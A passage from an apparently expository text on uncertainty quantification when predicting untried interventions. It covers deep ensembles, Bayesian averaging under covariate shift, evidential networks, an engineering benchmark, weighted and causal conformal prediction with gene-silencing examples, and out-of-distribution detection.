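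Ensembles owe much of their reputation to a 2019 comparison by Ovadia and colleagues, which found that they were less overconfident than the alternatives when classifying artificially corrupted data. A natural explanation was that members disagree more as the data move away from the training set. *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?* (Abe, Buchanan and colleagues, 2022) tested this with ten ensembles trained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, and three on the larger ImageNet. Members did disagree more on shifted images, but the difference nearly vanished when the comparison was limited to shifted and ordinary images on which the individual networks were equally uncertain on average. The disagreement therefore gave almost no warning beyond the individual networks' own probabilities. A single larger network matched the ensemble in accuracy and in the quality of its uncertainty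 estimates.

That result may not extend to every kind of shift. In McAfee and Barnes's El Niño forecasts, disagreement did indicate growing error under simulated warming, while the networks' estimates of aleatoric uncertainty became less reliable.

### When a more exact posterior makes predictions worse

Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues (2021), in *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift*, found that even a more accurate approximation of the posterior than variational inference can predict worse than a single ordinary network when the inputs change. They sampled a network's weights from the posterior with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, which is slow but accurate, and averaged the predictions of the sampled networks. For comparison, they trained a single network in the ordinary way with a penalty on large weights, which approximates the most probable weights. On ordinary CIFAR-10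 test images, the Bayesian average was more accurate by over 5 percentage points. On heavily pixelated images, its accuracy was 44%, compared with 69% for the single network.

The cause is inputs that never varied during training. In MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, the corner pixels are always black, with a value of 0. The network multiplies each pixel by a weight, and 0 times any weight is 0, so the training data contain no information about the weights on these pixels. Izmailov and colleagues prove that such a weight's posterior is the same as its prior if the prior treats it as independent of the other weights. The single network sets the weight to its most probable value under the prior, normally 0. A corner pixel that is grey at test time then has no effect on the single network's output, but each sampled network multiplies it by a random number.

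These random contributions do not cancel when the analyst averages over networks. If z is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation s, the average of max(0, z) is about 0.4s. The grey pixel therefore shifts the average prediction by an amount that comes from the prior alone. In models that are linear in their parameters, such as Bayesian linear regression, the contributions average to zero, so the pixel widens the error bar without shifting the mean prediction. Gaussian-process regression typically avoids this shift for the same reason.

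Izmailov and colleagues extend the proof to any fixed linear relation among the inputs, and interventions often break such relations. Suppose genes A and B always have equal expression in untouched cells. The data can then determine the sum of their weights but not the difference, which keeps its prior distribution. That difference has no effect on predictions for untouched cells, but it does affect them when only gene A is silenced. Izmailov and colleagues saw this pattern in the digits, where noise along the 50 directions in which the training images varied least hurt the Bayesian average but barely affected the single network.

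Deep ensembles largely avoid the problem because each member is close to a single fitted network, with weights near 0 on directions that never varied. This is the right behaviour for corrupted photographs, where the noise is irrelevant, but it could be badly wrong for an intervention. A gene that is silent in every training cell may have a large effect once activated, and members that all put a weight near 0 on it will all predict that activating it does nothing. Without the penalty on large weights, those weights would stay at their random starting values, and the members would disagree somewhat. Sampling from the posterior harms the prediction here, but the spread of the samples at least reflects that the data never determined the weight.

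Izmailov and colleagues propose a prior with low variance along directions in which the training inputs barely changed. This prior improved accuracy on most corruptions and made the Bayesian average competitive with deep ensembles, though the average did worse than the single network on images with altered contrast. By the same reasoning, the prior would also suppress the rise in uncertainty that could signal a newly activated gene. The main experiments measure accuracy rather than coverage, and they mostly use small networks because the sampling takes so much computation.

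### Evidential networks and the ranking defence

An *evidential network* produces its uncertainty in a single pass by outputting the parameters of a distribution over possible distributions. *Deep Evidential Regression* (2019) does this for numerical outcomes, but the version for categories is simpler. Suppose a network predicts whether a marker gene's expression will fall, stay the same or rise by outputting three positive numbers. Their proportions give the predicted probabilities, and a larger total means more confidence. Outputs of (2, 16, 2) and (20, 160, 20) both predict 10%, 80% and 10%, but the standard deviation around the 80% is about 9 percentage points for the first and about 3 for the second.

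Shen, Ryu and colleagues (2024) show in *Are Uncertainty Quantification Capabilities of Evidential Deep Learning a Mirage?* that, for a wide class of these methods, the total does not grow with the amount of training data. It would if it reflected epistemic uncertainty. Training pulls each of the three numbers towards 1 + p/λ, where p is the true probability of that outcome and λ is a setting the analyst chooses. The target for the total is therefore 3 + 1/λ, which is 103 if λ is 0.01 and 13 if λ is 0.1, regardless of the number of training cells. When Shen and colleagues trained such networks on increasingly large samples of real data, accuracy rose while the estimated epistemic uncertainty stayed almost constant. The estimate of aleatoric uncertainty also changed with λ, although λ has nothing to do with how random the outcome is.

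They attribute the problem to using a single network, which doesn't represent the other networks that would fit the data equally well. They think evidential networks work more like detectors of unfamiliar inputs, and they accept that use. To fix the problem, they train several networks on random subsets of the data, then train one evidential network to reproduce the spread of their predictions. This did better in their tests, but training several networks uses up much of the time saved by training only one. The evidential network would presumably also reproduce any error that the several networks share.

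A defender of these measures can reply that many decisions need only the order of the scores. *Is Epistemic Uncertainty Faithfully Represented by Evidential Deep Learning Methods?* (2024), itself a critique, describes the measures as relative rather than absolute, and *PRESCRIBE* (Cheng, Chi and colleagues, 2025) trains an evidential score specifically to rank predictions about silenced genes. *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026) gives theoretical support for part of this reply. According to that paper, total uncertainty is the best score for deciding which predictions to discard, so a wrong split between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty does no harm if the total still ranks cases correctly. The split does matter if the aim is to find predictions that a better model could improve.

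Recent evidence on images suggests that the scores may not rank predictions well. Hofman, Damke and colleagues (2026), in *probly*, compared many uncertainty methods on ImageNet. When each method's least certain predictions were withheld, the two evidential methods did consistently worse than an ordinary single network. They were also among the worst at recognizing kinds of images absent from training, a task on which deep ensembles clearly beat the single network. These results weaken the case for even the use that Shen and colleagues accept, although a score trained to rank perturbations, as in PRESCRIBE, might do better than these general-purpose ones.

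### Twelve methods under graded shift

Ranking well does not guarantee coverage, as a recent benchmark of numerical predictions shows. Lawal, Pasbanigoloojeh and Bilbis (2026), in *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift*, tested twelve methods on seven engineering data sets. Each method produced 95% intervals in three settings:

- In the random split, training and test cases come from the same range of conditions.
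- Under soft shift, test cases concentrate at one end of a variable such as ship speed, but still overlap with the training cases.
- Under hard shift, five data sets require extrapolation: older concrete, buildings with more glazing, hotter days at a power plant, and higher speeds for a yacht hull and a naval vessel. The other two involve an engine fault absent from training and an air-quality sensor entering its first winter.

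Lawal and colleagues tuned every method using only data from the training conditions and repeated each run with five random seeds. The table shows average coverage over the seven data sets. Width is the average interval width as a share of the outcome's full range. The four conformal methods adjust a model's intervals using its errors on data held back from training.

| Method | Random split | Soft shift | Soft shift, worst subgroup | Hard shift | Width, hard shift |
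|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian process | 93% | 87% | 79% | 70% | 56% |
| Variational Bayesian network | 96% | 90% | 81% | 54% | 29% |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 96% | 93% | 85% | 65% | 31% |
| Deep ensemble (five networks) | 96% | 91% | 81% | 60% | 41% |
| Boosted trees, normal distribution | 88% | 81% | 72% | 40% | 15% |
| Quantile forest | 93% | 92% | 87% | 55% | 26% |
| Boosted trees, quantiles | 81% | 81% | 72% | 48% | 25% |
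| Quantile network | 90% | 85% | 77% | 46% | 27% |
| Split conformal | 96% | 89% | 79% | 48% | 22% |
| Conformal quantile regression | 96% | 91% | 83% | 56% | 31% |
| Conformal Gaussian process | 96% | 94% | 90% | 75% | 67% |
| Weighted conformal* | 96% | 95% | 91% | 88% | 36% |

*This method does not always give a finite interval. Under hard shift, it gave none for 85% of cases on average, and its coverage is calculated only from the remaining cases.

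The neural methods look excellent on a random split, and their averages fall only slightly under soft shift. The worst subgroup is more informative, because in three of the data sets it is the group furthest from the training conditions. Under hard shift, all eleven methods that always return a prediction fall far short of 95%. Lawal and colleagues detected no consistent difference in interval quality between these methods, but a test on only seven data sets has little power.

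The deep ensemble did become less certain under hard shift, and its members generally disagreed more where their errors were larger. The rank correlation between interval width and error size had a median of 0.65 across the data sets. However, the intervals were still too narrow and covered only 60% of outcomes. An analyst with some measured outcomes from the new conditions might be able to rescale the intervals. Lawal and colleagues did not test whether a rescaling learned from the old conditions would work.

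Gaussian processes reached higher coverage because their intervals were wider, and the width depended on the kernel. On the naval data, the default kernel's intervals covered every outcome but were twice as wide as the outcome's full range, which makes them useless. Tuning selected other kernels, and coverage fell to 80%. On the building data, tuning raised coverage from 8% to 48%.

Coverage fell on the winter sensor data even though the inputs gave little sign of a change. On any single input, at most 1.6% of the winter cases lay outside the training range, but the cold season and the ageing of the sensor had altered the relation between its readings and the true carbon monoxide level. From December to March, the Gaussian process covered 69–74% of outcomes each month and the deep ensemble 77–84%, whereas both had covered at least 93% of held-out hours from before December. Coverage was lower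 still on the five data sets that required extrapolation, averaging 46% across the eleven methods, compared with 81% on the sensor and the engines.

None of these results involve an intervention on a living cell or a climate, but glazing and hull speed are variables that a designer sets. The two data sets come from a building simulator and a towing tank, where no unrecorded operator habits link the inputs to the outcome, so hidden confounding did not cause the intervals to fail.

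Validation on the training conditions also gave almost no guidance about which settings to trust under hard shift. Across 280 comparisons, gains from tuning on the training conditions had a rank correlation of 0.04 with gains under hard shift, compared with 0.33 on the random split and 0.40 under soft shift. Lawal and colleagues conclude that an engineer facing conditions outside the data must take a few measurements under the new conditions, use physical constraints such as a known limit on the response, or decline to predict.

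## When does conformal prediction keep its coverage for an action not yet tried?

Conformal prediction uses a model's past errors to build prediction intervals. Vladimir Vovk and colleagues pioneered it in the 1990s, and it works with any model, including an ensemble whose own error bars are far too narrow. Its coverage guarantee requires the past cases and the new one to be exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information, but it assumes nothing about the shape of the noise or the quality of the model. An action that nobody has tried may well break exchangeability.

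### From nine errors to an interval

The most common version, *split conformal prediction*, has four steps:

1. Train the model on one part of the data.
2. Predict n further cases, the calibration set, and record the size of each error.
3. Choose a permitted failure rate α, such as 0.1 for a 90% interval. Multiply n + 1 by 1 − α and round up to get a whole number k.
4. Report each new prediction plus or minus the k-th smallest calibration error. If k is larger than n, the interval is infinite.

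Suppose a laboratory silences nine genes not used in training and compares the predicted expression of a marker gene with the measured one. The errors, in percentage points, are 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 9 and 20. The interval extends either side of the prediction by the kth smallest error. For an 80% interval, k is (9 + 1) × 0.8 = 8, and the eighth smallest error is 9. If the model predicts 92% for a tenth gene, the interval runs from 83% to 101%. A 90% interval uses the ninth error and runs from 72% to 112%. For 95%, k rounds up to 10, and the interval is infinite because nine errors are too few to set a limit at that level.

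If the ten genes are exchangeable, the tenth error is equally likely to take any of the ten ranks. It therefore has probability 8/10 of being among the eight smallest, which is exactly when it is no larger than the eighth-smallest calibration error. In general, if there are no ties, coverage lies between 1 − α and 1 − α + 1/(n + 1) (Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues, 2019, *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*). A poor model keeps this coverage, but its intervals are wide.

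This probability is an average over possible calibration sets as well as new cases, but a laboratory has only one calibration set. If that set contains nine errors, the laboratory's 80% intervals may cover anywhere from about 57% to 96% of new genes (the range for the middle 90% of possible calibration sets).

Exchangeability is reasonable if the laboratory draws all ten genes at random from one list. If it calibrates on enzymes and then silences a transcription factor, the tenth error is more likely to be the largest. One remedy is to calibrate each kind of action separately, which is called *Mondrian* conformal prediction. The cases then have to be exchangeable only within each group, but each group needs at least four calibration cases of its own for an 80% interval and nine for a 90% interval. *Kandinsky Conformal Prediction* (Bairaktari, Wu and Wu, 2025) extends this to overlapping groups,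 so that one gene could count both as a transcription factor and as essential for survival. The extension was tested on predicting income and detecting toxic comments, neither of which involves interventions.

### Reweighting, and where the interval becomes infinite

Suppose three of the nine genes code for transcription factors, with errors of 5, 9 and 20, and the next campaign will choose transcription factors two times in three instead of one in three. Tibshirani and colleagues restore the guarantee with *weighted conformal prediction*, which gives each calibration case a weight w(x) equal to the frequency of its input x in the new setting divided by its frequency in the old one. The weight is 2 for a transcription factor and ½ for an enzyme. The new case is weighted by the same rule, but its error is unknown, so the method treats that error as infinite. The half-width of the interval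 is the smallest error at which the accumulated weight reaches 1 − α of the total.

If the next gene codes for a transcription factor, the total weight is 6 × ½ + 3 × 2 + 2 = 11, and the errors within an 80% interval must carry at least 8.8 of it. The eight smallest errors carry only 7, so the interval must also include the ninth, and its half-width rises from 9 to 20. Reweighting also reduces the effective sample size, which a common formula, (Σw)²/Σw², puts at 6 for these nine genes.

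The interval becomes infinite whenever the new case's weight is more than a fraction α of the total. If the campaign silences only transcription factors, each enzyme gets weight 0 and each transcription factor gets weight 3. The new gene then has 3 of the total weight of 12, or 25%. An 80% interval has α = 20%, so it would be infinite here.

The problem can be worse for a held-out intervention. If the model's only input is the identity of the silenced gene, no calibration case resembles the new one. The new case therefore gets all the weight, and the interval is infinite at any confidence level. The theorem excludes this situation because it requires every input possible in the new setting to be possible in the old one. An infinite interval is still the right answer, since nothing in the data limits the error.

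To get a finite interval, the analyst has to describe actions by features that they share, such as a gene's function or which genes rise and fall with it. The guarantee then depends on the assumption that the model's errors have the same distribution for tried and untried genes with the same features. Even with shared features, tried and untried actions can overlap poorly. In the engineering benchmark of the previous section, weighted conformal prediction gave no finite interval for 85% of cases under hard shift.

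Tibshirani and colleagues tested the method on 1,503 measurements of the noise from aircraft wing sections. They created a covariate shift by resampling the test cases, and averaged over 5,000 random splits of the data. Ordinary 90% intervals covered 90.2% of outcomes without the shift and 82.2% with it. Weighted intervals covered 90.8%. The analyst rarely knows the weights, but can estimate them by training a classifier to tell calibration inputs from new ones. If the classifier gives an input probability p of being new, the input's weight is p/(1 − p). Intervals using estimated weights covered 91.0%.

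This was a favourable test, because resampling leaves the relation between inputs and outcome unchanged and guarantees overlap. Even so, one of the two classifiers was sometimes certain that an input was new, which would give that input infinite weight. Tibshirani and colleagues therefore limited the classifier's probabilities to between 0.01 and 0.99. This limit is harmless when overlap is known to exist, but for an untried action it could replace a justified infinite interval with a finite one that has no coverage guarantee.

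Reweighting cannot restore coverage after a mechanism shift. In the cells with the unrecorded nutrient, coverage falls even though every covariate weight equals 1. *Coverage Guarantees for Pseudo-Calibrated Conformal Prediction under Distribution Shift* (Siahkali, Verma and Gupta, 2026) studies image classifiers when the relation between image and label may change. With a coverage target of 80%, prediction sets calibrated on clean handwritten digits contained the true label for 24% of the most strongly distorted digits.

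Calibrating on the distorted images with the classifier's own guesses in place of the true labels raised coverage to 33%, and replacing uncertain guesses with random labels raised it to 53%. Calibrating with the true labels gave 80%, but the prediction sets then contained 5.5 of the ten digits on average. For an experimenter, the true labels would correspond to measured outcomes of the new action.

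### How much coverage can a mismatch cost?

Sometimes an analyst suspects that the data have drifted but can't calculate the weights. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability*, bound the damage without assuming anything about the kind of shift. The bound uses *total variation distance*, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event. It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that never overlap. The analyst fixes a weight between 0 and 1 for each calibration case in advance, and the new case gets weight 1. If the cases are independent,

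loss of coverage ≤ 2 × Σ (share of total weight of case i) × dᵢ

where dᵢ is the distance between the distribution of the model's error on case i and that of its error on the new case.

Suppose a laboratory has 40 recent interventions with d = 0.02 and 40 old ones with d = 0.3, perhaps because it has since changed its equipment. If every intervention gets a weight of 1, the loss of coverage could reach 2 × (0.8 + 12)/81, or 32 percentage points, so a 90% interval is guaranteed only 58% coverage. Reducing the weight of each old intervention to 0.1 raises the guaranteed minimum to 81%, and reducing it to 0 raises the minimum to 86%. But lower weights also reduce the effective number of calibration cases, and if every weight is 0, the loss is zero but the interval is infinite.

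These are worst cases, and real coverage may be much better. In Barber and colleagues' test on Australian electricity data, ordinary conformal intervals lost coverage over a long period, while weighting recent data more heavily kept coverage close to 90%.

The bound depends on the model's errors rather than on the inputs, so coverage will not suffer for a gene unlike any the laboratory has silenced before if the errors on it follow the usual distribution. However, nobody can measure dᵢ for an untried action, because that would require errors from the action itself. Barber and colleagues argue that rough prior knowledge, such as that older data are less relevant, is often enough to choose sensible weights. That works for gradual drift. For a new kind of drug or an unusually central gene, dᵢ could be close to 1, and the bound would then guarantee nothing.

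### The outcome of the treatment a patient did not get

In medicine, the untried action is often an ordinary treatment that the patient did not receive. Suppose a doctor wants a prediction interval for how an untreated patient would have fared with a drug. The model's errors can be measured only on patients who took the drug, and those patients may differ from untreated ones in age or severity of illness. If the records include every common cause of treatment and outcome, the difference between the groups is a covariate shift, and weighted conformal prediction applies.

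Lei and Candès developed this approach in 2021. By Bayes' rule, a treated patient's weight is proportional to (1 − π(x))/π(x), where π(x) is the probability that a patient with records x receives the drug. This ratio is 0.25 when π(x) is 80% and 9 when it is 10%. If π(x) is 0 for the untreated patient, no treated patient resembles them, and the interval is infinite.

In a trial that assigns treatment by coin toss, all the weights are equal and ordinary conformal prediction is enough. If the analyst must estimate the treatment probabilities, the coverage guarantee becomes approximate. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) lists Lei and Candès among the works that prove such guarantees. Taufiq extends the idea from single treatments to a new rule for choosing treatments. His intervals vary with the patient's records, and he also assumes no hidden confounding.

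An interval for the *effect* of a treatment on one person is harder to obtain, because nobody observes the same person both with and without it. If an untreated patient took 16 days to recover and would have taken 4 to 12 days with the drug, the drug would have saved 4 to 12 days. For a new patient, both outcomes are unknown. One safe method is to make a 95% interval for each outcome and take the smallest and largest possible differences between them. If the intervals are 4 to 12 days with the drug and 8 to 16 without it, the drug could shorten recovery by up to 12 days or lengthen it by up to 4. This interval has at least 90% coverage but is often too wide to be useful.

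A narrower interval for the individual effect requires an assumption about how a person's outcomes with and without treatment are related. Bodik (2026), in *Retrospective Counterfactual Prediction by Conditioning on the Factual Outcome*, expresses this relationship as the correlation ρ between the two outcomes among people with the same records. Data on one outcome per person can't determine ρ, even without hidden confounding. If both outcomes have a standard deviation of 2 days, the individual effect has a standard deviation of 2.8 days when ρ = 0 and 0.9 days when ρ = 0.9.

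The correlation also matters when a patient's actual outcome is known. Suppose the model predicted 12 ± 4 days without the drug and 8 ± 4 days with it, and the untreated patient took 16 days. Bodik's method shifts the second prediction by the correlation ρ times the 4-day error in the first, and multiplies the interval's width by √(1 − ρ²). With ρ = 0.6, the new interval is 10.4 ± 3.2 days. If that correlation is correct and the outcomes are normally distributed, the original interval of 4 to 12 days covers only about 79% of patients who took 16 days untreated, even though it covers 90% of all patients with the same records.

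Bodik reports that estimates of the dependence across more than 30 real data sets were always positive and typically above 0.5. He recommends trying a range of values for it and checking whether the conclusion changes. The coverage guarantee for his intervals, unlike the basic conformal guarantee, holds only in the limit of large samples and only if the assumed dependence is right.

Jin, Ren and Candès (2023) address hidden confounding of limited strength. One way to handle it is to assume the worst weights that the limit allows. Let Γ again limit how far the odds of treatment may depend on a patient's unseen outcome. With Γ = 2, the correct weight for a treated patient lies between half and twice the weight calculated from the records. The analyst halves the weights of patients whose errors fit inside the interval and doubles the weights of the other patients, including the new one. If the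 weights from the records are all equal, each error outside the interval then counts four times as much as each error inside it. A 90% interval therefore has to reach about the 97th percentile of the calibration errors instead of the 90th, and requires at least 36 treated patients instead of nine.

### Widening the interval after a miss

Gibbs and Candès (2021) instead adapt the intervals as outcomes arrive. According to Barber and colleagues, the method compares the coverage achieved so far with the target and adjusts α for the next prediction.

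For example, a rule could start at α = 0.1, lower α by 0.045 after each miss and raise it by 0.005 after each success. These adjustments balance when one interval in ten misses, whatever causes the errors. The rule could suit a laboratory that silences a few genes every week, but it can't help someone who plants only one forest, because they have no later interval to correct. Even in the laboratory, the first intervals after a change are as poor as those of the ordinary method, and it takes three misses in a row to push α below zero and make the interval infinite.

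### Calibrating on interventions that leave the target alone

Asiaee and colleagues instead use causal structure to find past interventions that are exchangeable with the new one. Silencing a gene changes a target gene only if the target is downstream of it in the causal graph. If the new intervention leaves the target unchanged, the model's error should resemble its errors for past interventions that also left the target unchanged. The method therefore calibrates only on those "safe" interventions.

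They give an example with 50 past interventions, in which the five that affect the target have the largest errors. Ordinary 90% calibration uses the 46th smallest of the 50 errors, which belongs to one of those five. Calibration on the 45 safe interventions uses the 42nd smallest of their errors, so the interval is narrower and still has at least 90% coverage.

The guarantee applies only to targets that the new intervention does not affect. Nobody knows the full causal diagram, so Asiaee and colleagues estimate which interventions leave each target unaffected. They start with a list of the genes whose expression changed significantly after each silencing. Suppose silencing B changes A, C and D, while silencing A changes C and E. Since B affects A, everything downstream of A should also be downstream of B. E is missing from B's list, so the algorithm treats E's change after silencing A as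 a false positive and counts E as unaffected by A.

Discarding a safe intervention only loses the algorithm a calibration case, but admitting one that affects the target can lower coverage. Comparing lists reduces the first kind of error by removing false alarms, but it can only increase the second. If B affects E and the laboratory missed it, the algorithm wrongly admits A. The proven limit on such wrong admissions therefore grows with the number of lists the algorithm compares.

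The main theorem gives the cost. If a fraction δ of the n selected interventions actually affect the target, then

coverage ≥ 1 − α − δn/((1 − δ)n + 1)

With 40 interventions and a 90% target, two mistakes lower the guaranteed coverage to about 85%. The analyst can compensate by subtracting the possible loss of coverage from α and calibrating at this stricter level. With two mistakes, α falls from 0.1 to 0.049, and the interval must use the largest of the 40 errors. With three, α is 0.021, which requires an infinite interval, and with four it is negative.

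The published proof supports a much better guarantee. In the worst case, the wrongly admitted errors are tiny and rank lowest. Ordinary calibration uses the 37th of 40 errors, so if two are tiny, the 37th error overall is the 35th of the 38 valid ones. The new error is equally likely to take any of 39 ranks among the valid errors, so coverage is at least 35/39, or 89.7%. The algebra in the proof also gives a coverage loss of α × δn/((1 − δ)n + 1), but the last step replaces α with 1, which makes the loss ten times as large for a 90% interval.

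| Wrong inclusions among 40 | Published minimum coverage | Minimum from the proof | Error used after published correction | Error used after correction from the proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90.0% | 90.0% | 37th | 37th |
| 1 | 87.5% | 89.8% | 38th | 37th |
| 2 | 84.9% | 89.5% | 40th | 38th |
| 3 | 82.1% | 89.2% | infinite | 38th |
| 4 | 79.2% | 88.9% | infinite | 38th |

By the same reasoning, a 90% interval can stay finite as long as at least nine of the 40 interventions are truly safe. The largest error among those nine would alone give 90% coverage, and the largest error among all 40 is at least as large.

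A simulation agrees with the stronger guarantee. When Asiaee and colleagues replaced 30% of the errors in a calibration set of about 119 with much smaller ones, coverage fell from 90.5% to 86.7%. The published minimum is about 48%, and the minimum from the proof is about 86%. They expect wrongly admitted interventions in real screens to have larger errors than safe ones, which would widen the interval and protect coverage.

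### The gene-silencing test in K562 cells

Asiaee and colleagues also tested the method on a genome-scale silencing screen in K562 cells, a human leukaemia line. They took the 50 silenced genes with the most cells and measured the effects on about 5,000 other genes. They used five of the silenced genes for training, about 40 for calibration and five for testing. Because they had no known causal diagram, they labelled the 10% of genes that changed most after each silencing as affected. The "proxy oracle" in the table uses these labels to select safe interventions. The target coverage was 90%, and the widths are in log-fold change, the logarithm of expression relative to control cells.

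| Calibration method | Coverage | Average width | Finite intervals |
|---|---|---|---|
| All interventions | 0.888 | 0.349 | 100% |
| Estimated safe interventions | 0.888 | 0.349 | 100% |
| Estimated safe interventions, corrected | 0.906* | 0.329* | 59.8% |
| Proxy oracle | 0.864 | 0.306 | 100% |
| Weights from similarity in control cells | 0.925 | 0.391 | 100% |

*Only for cases with a finite interval.

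The first two rows are the same, so selecting interventions made no difference until the correction was added. The corrected method's coverage exceeded 90%, but only for the 59.8% of cases in which it gave a finite interval, so its width isn't comparable with the others. It also used the contamination level, calculated from the proxy labels, which a laboratory would not have. That level was about 8%, or roughly three wrong inclusions in 40, which is where the published correction starts to produce infinite intervals. A correction based on the proof would probably have avoided most of them.

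The proxy oracle had the lowest coverage, although it should have been the best selector. Asiaee and colleagues suggest that indirect effects and differences between batches of cells kept even the "safe" interventions from being fully exchangeable. The weighted method gave more weight to silenced genes whose expression resembled that of the new gene in control cells. It had the highest coverage and the widest intervals. But its effective sample size was 40.0, so the weights must have been nearly equal across interventions, and the extra width may have come mainly from the weight on the new gene itself.

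These differences are all small for a test on five silenced genes. Even under perfect exchangeability, the true coverage for a target varies with which 40 interventions are in the calibration set, with a standard deviation of about 4.6 percentage points, and all the targets share the same 40. When Asiaee and colleagues resampled the calibration errors at the same sample size, the corrected method's coverage was 0.890 instead of 0.906.

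The test also left out the 10% of target genes that responded most to each held-out silencing, identified from the measured response. A biologist planning a new experiment doesn't have that measurement yet, and usually wants to know about the genes that will change. Calibrating for those genes would require past interventions that changed the target gene in a comparable way, a problem Asiaee and colleagues leave open.

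## Can out-of-distribution detection tell which actions a model cannot predict?

A laboratory that cannot calibrate its intervals for a new action could decline to use the model when the action looks unlike the training data. *Out-of-distribution detection* automates this decision. A detector scores how unusual each model input is and flags those that score above a threshold. Researchers usually grade a detector by its AUROC, the probability that it scores a randomly chosen input from outside the training distribution as more unusual than a randomly chosen one from inside it. The AUROC is 0.5 for random guessing and 1 for a perfect detector.

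The score can be a density under a generative model, a distance to the training data, or the predictive model's own uncertainty.

### Low density is not the same as being foreign

A generative model learns the probability density p(x) of the training inputs, and the natural rule is to flag inputs whose density is low. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018), in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, showed that this rule can fail badly. They trained a generative model called Glow on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of animals and vehicles, and then tested it on pictures of house numbers. New CIFAR-10 photographs averaged 3.46 bits per dimension and house numbers averaged 2.39, where a lower figure means a higher density. Each image consists of 3,072 values, so the density Glow assigned to a typical house number was about 2^3,300 times that of a typical CIFAR-10 photograph.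 Two other types of generative model also assigned higher densities to the house numbers. A Glow model trained on house numbers did not assign higher densities to the photographs.

Part of the explanation is that density can be highest where almost no data lie. Suppose a biologist records 100 genes in untreated cells, each gene varying independently with mean 0 and variance 1. The log density of a cell is a constant minus half the sum of its squared values, and that sum is about 100 for a typical cell. If a drug halves every gene's deviation from the mean, the sum falls to about 25, which almost never happens in untreated cells. Yet the density of a treated cell is about 10^16 times that of a typical untreated one. A detector could flag sums that are unusually low as well as unusually high. But a "typical" input can be defined in many ways, and Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Out-of-Distribution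 Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that these definitions can lead to very different decisions, with no principled way to choose among them.

Li and colleagues also argue that even a perfect density model would not solve the problem. By Bayes' rule, the odds that x is foreign depend on the ratio p(x | foreign)/p(x), and the density model supplies only the denominator. In their example, familiar data are normal with mean 0 and foreign data normal with mean 2, both with variance 1. A detector that uses the exact density of the familiar data flags values far from 0 in either direction and has an AUROC of about 0.86. A model that wrongly places the familiar data far below zero flags the highest values and has an AUROC of 0.92, because its error happens to point away from the foreign data. Unlike the ratio, the density also depends on the measurement scale, so switching from raw to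 logarithmic gene expression can reverse which of two cells counts as more unusual.

### Scores from inside the predictive model

Many detectors use the network that makes the predictions. Its last hidden layer turns each input into a list of numbers, called *features*, and the detector measures how far these lie from the features of the training data. For a classifier, a common choice is the Mahalanobis distance:

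D² = smallest value over classes c of (f − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f − μ_c)

where f is the new input's features, μ_c is the average for class c, and Σ is the covariance of the training features. The formula measures each direction in units of its usual spread, so a deviation counts for more in a direction that rarely varies.

Feature-based detectors can miss unfamiliar inputs because a network may discard information its training task doesn't need. Li and colleagues trained a network to distinguish aeroplanes, cats and trucks with 95% accuracy, then tested it on dogs. The dogs' features overlapped almost entirely with the cats', and the Mahalanobis detector's AUROC was 0.537, barely better than chance. A network that predicts one marker gene could likewise discard information about genes that didn't help in training, so the detector would miss a cell in which only those genes changed.

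Even when the features contain the necessary information, the detector has to find it among many irrelevant directions. Li and colleagues used the foreign images themselves to pick the most informative directions, which raised the AUROC by more than 10 percentage points on average. But directions chosen for one set of foreign images made detection worse on others, so a laboratory would need to know in advance how its new cases would differ before it could choose them.

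Other detectors use the classifier's uncertainty, often just the probability of its most likely label. A low probability means that the network has spread its probability over several labels, which can happen with an ordinary image that shows two objects. A foreign image can also closely resemble the images of one label and so get a high probability. Li and colleagues tested 14 networks trained on ImageNet, with thresholds that accepted 95% of familiar images. On average, more than 60% of the foreign images also passed.

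One reply is that the detector should use only epistemic uncertainty, such as the disagreement within an ensemble. Li and colleagues object that this disagreement shrinks as familiar data accumulate, although foreign inputs remain just as foreign. In their demonstration, a network with a Bayesian last layer became worse at detecting foreign images as its training set grew. The objection seems weaker for flexible models such as Gaussian processes, whose uncertainty far from the data barely shrinks as data accumulate elsewhere. Deep ensembles also detected foreign inputs well in the comparison by Hofman and colleagues. Disagreement can therefore be useful evidence that an input is novel, even if it measures something else.

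Another approach is to train the detector on examples of out-of-distribution data. Li and colleagues trained a network to recognize keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of "anything else". The network then correctly put bottles and cans, which resemble cups, in that class, but failed on hamsters and mice, which resemble porcupines. A detector trained on a laboratory's past failures could also miss a new kind of failure. Larger models help, but performance improves slowly with size. The features of a very large network pretrained on internet-scale data still left an irreducible error of over 5% on the hardest ImageNet comparison.

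A scientist could also reply that an input from a different distribution is not a problem as long as the model predicts its outcome well. The detector in the next section is based on this view.

### The area of applicability

Meyer and Pebesma (2020), in *Predicting into unknown space?*, developed a detector for environmental maps, where a model trained on data from sampled sites predicts values everywhere else. They define the *area of applicability* as the places where the model's average error should match its cross-validation error, which is measured by repeatedly holding back part of the data and predicting it from the rest.

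The method first puts each predictor on a common scale by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation. The distance between sites a and b is then

d(a, b) = √( Σ wⱼ² (zₐⱼ − z_bⱼ)² )

where zₐⱼ is the scaled value of predictor j at site a, and wⱼ is that predictor's importance in the trained model. A new site k gets a *dissimilarity index*:

DIₖ = (distance from k to the nearest training site) / (average distance between training sites)

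Suppose a model predicts tree cover from temperature and rainfall. Temperature has a standard deviation of 5 °C and an importance of 2, while rainfall has a standard deviation of 400 mm and an importance of 1. The average distance between training sites is 2.7. If a new site has the same temperature as its nearest training site but 400 mm more rain, the distance between them is 1 and the new site's index is 1/2.7, or 0.37. If it instead has the same rainfall but is 5 °C warmer, the distance is 2 and the index is 0.74.

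To set the threshold, the analyst calculates the same index for every training site, using its nearest neighbour from a different fold, and takes the 95th percentile. If the threshold is 0.6, the wetter site is inside the area of applicability and the warmer one is outside.

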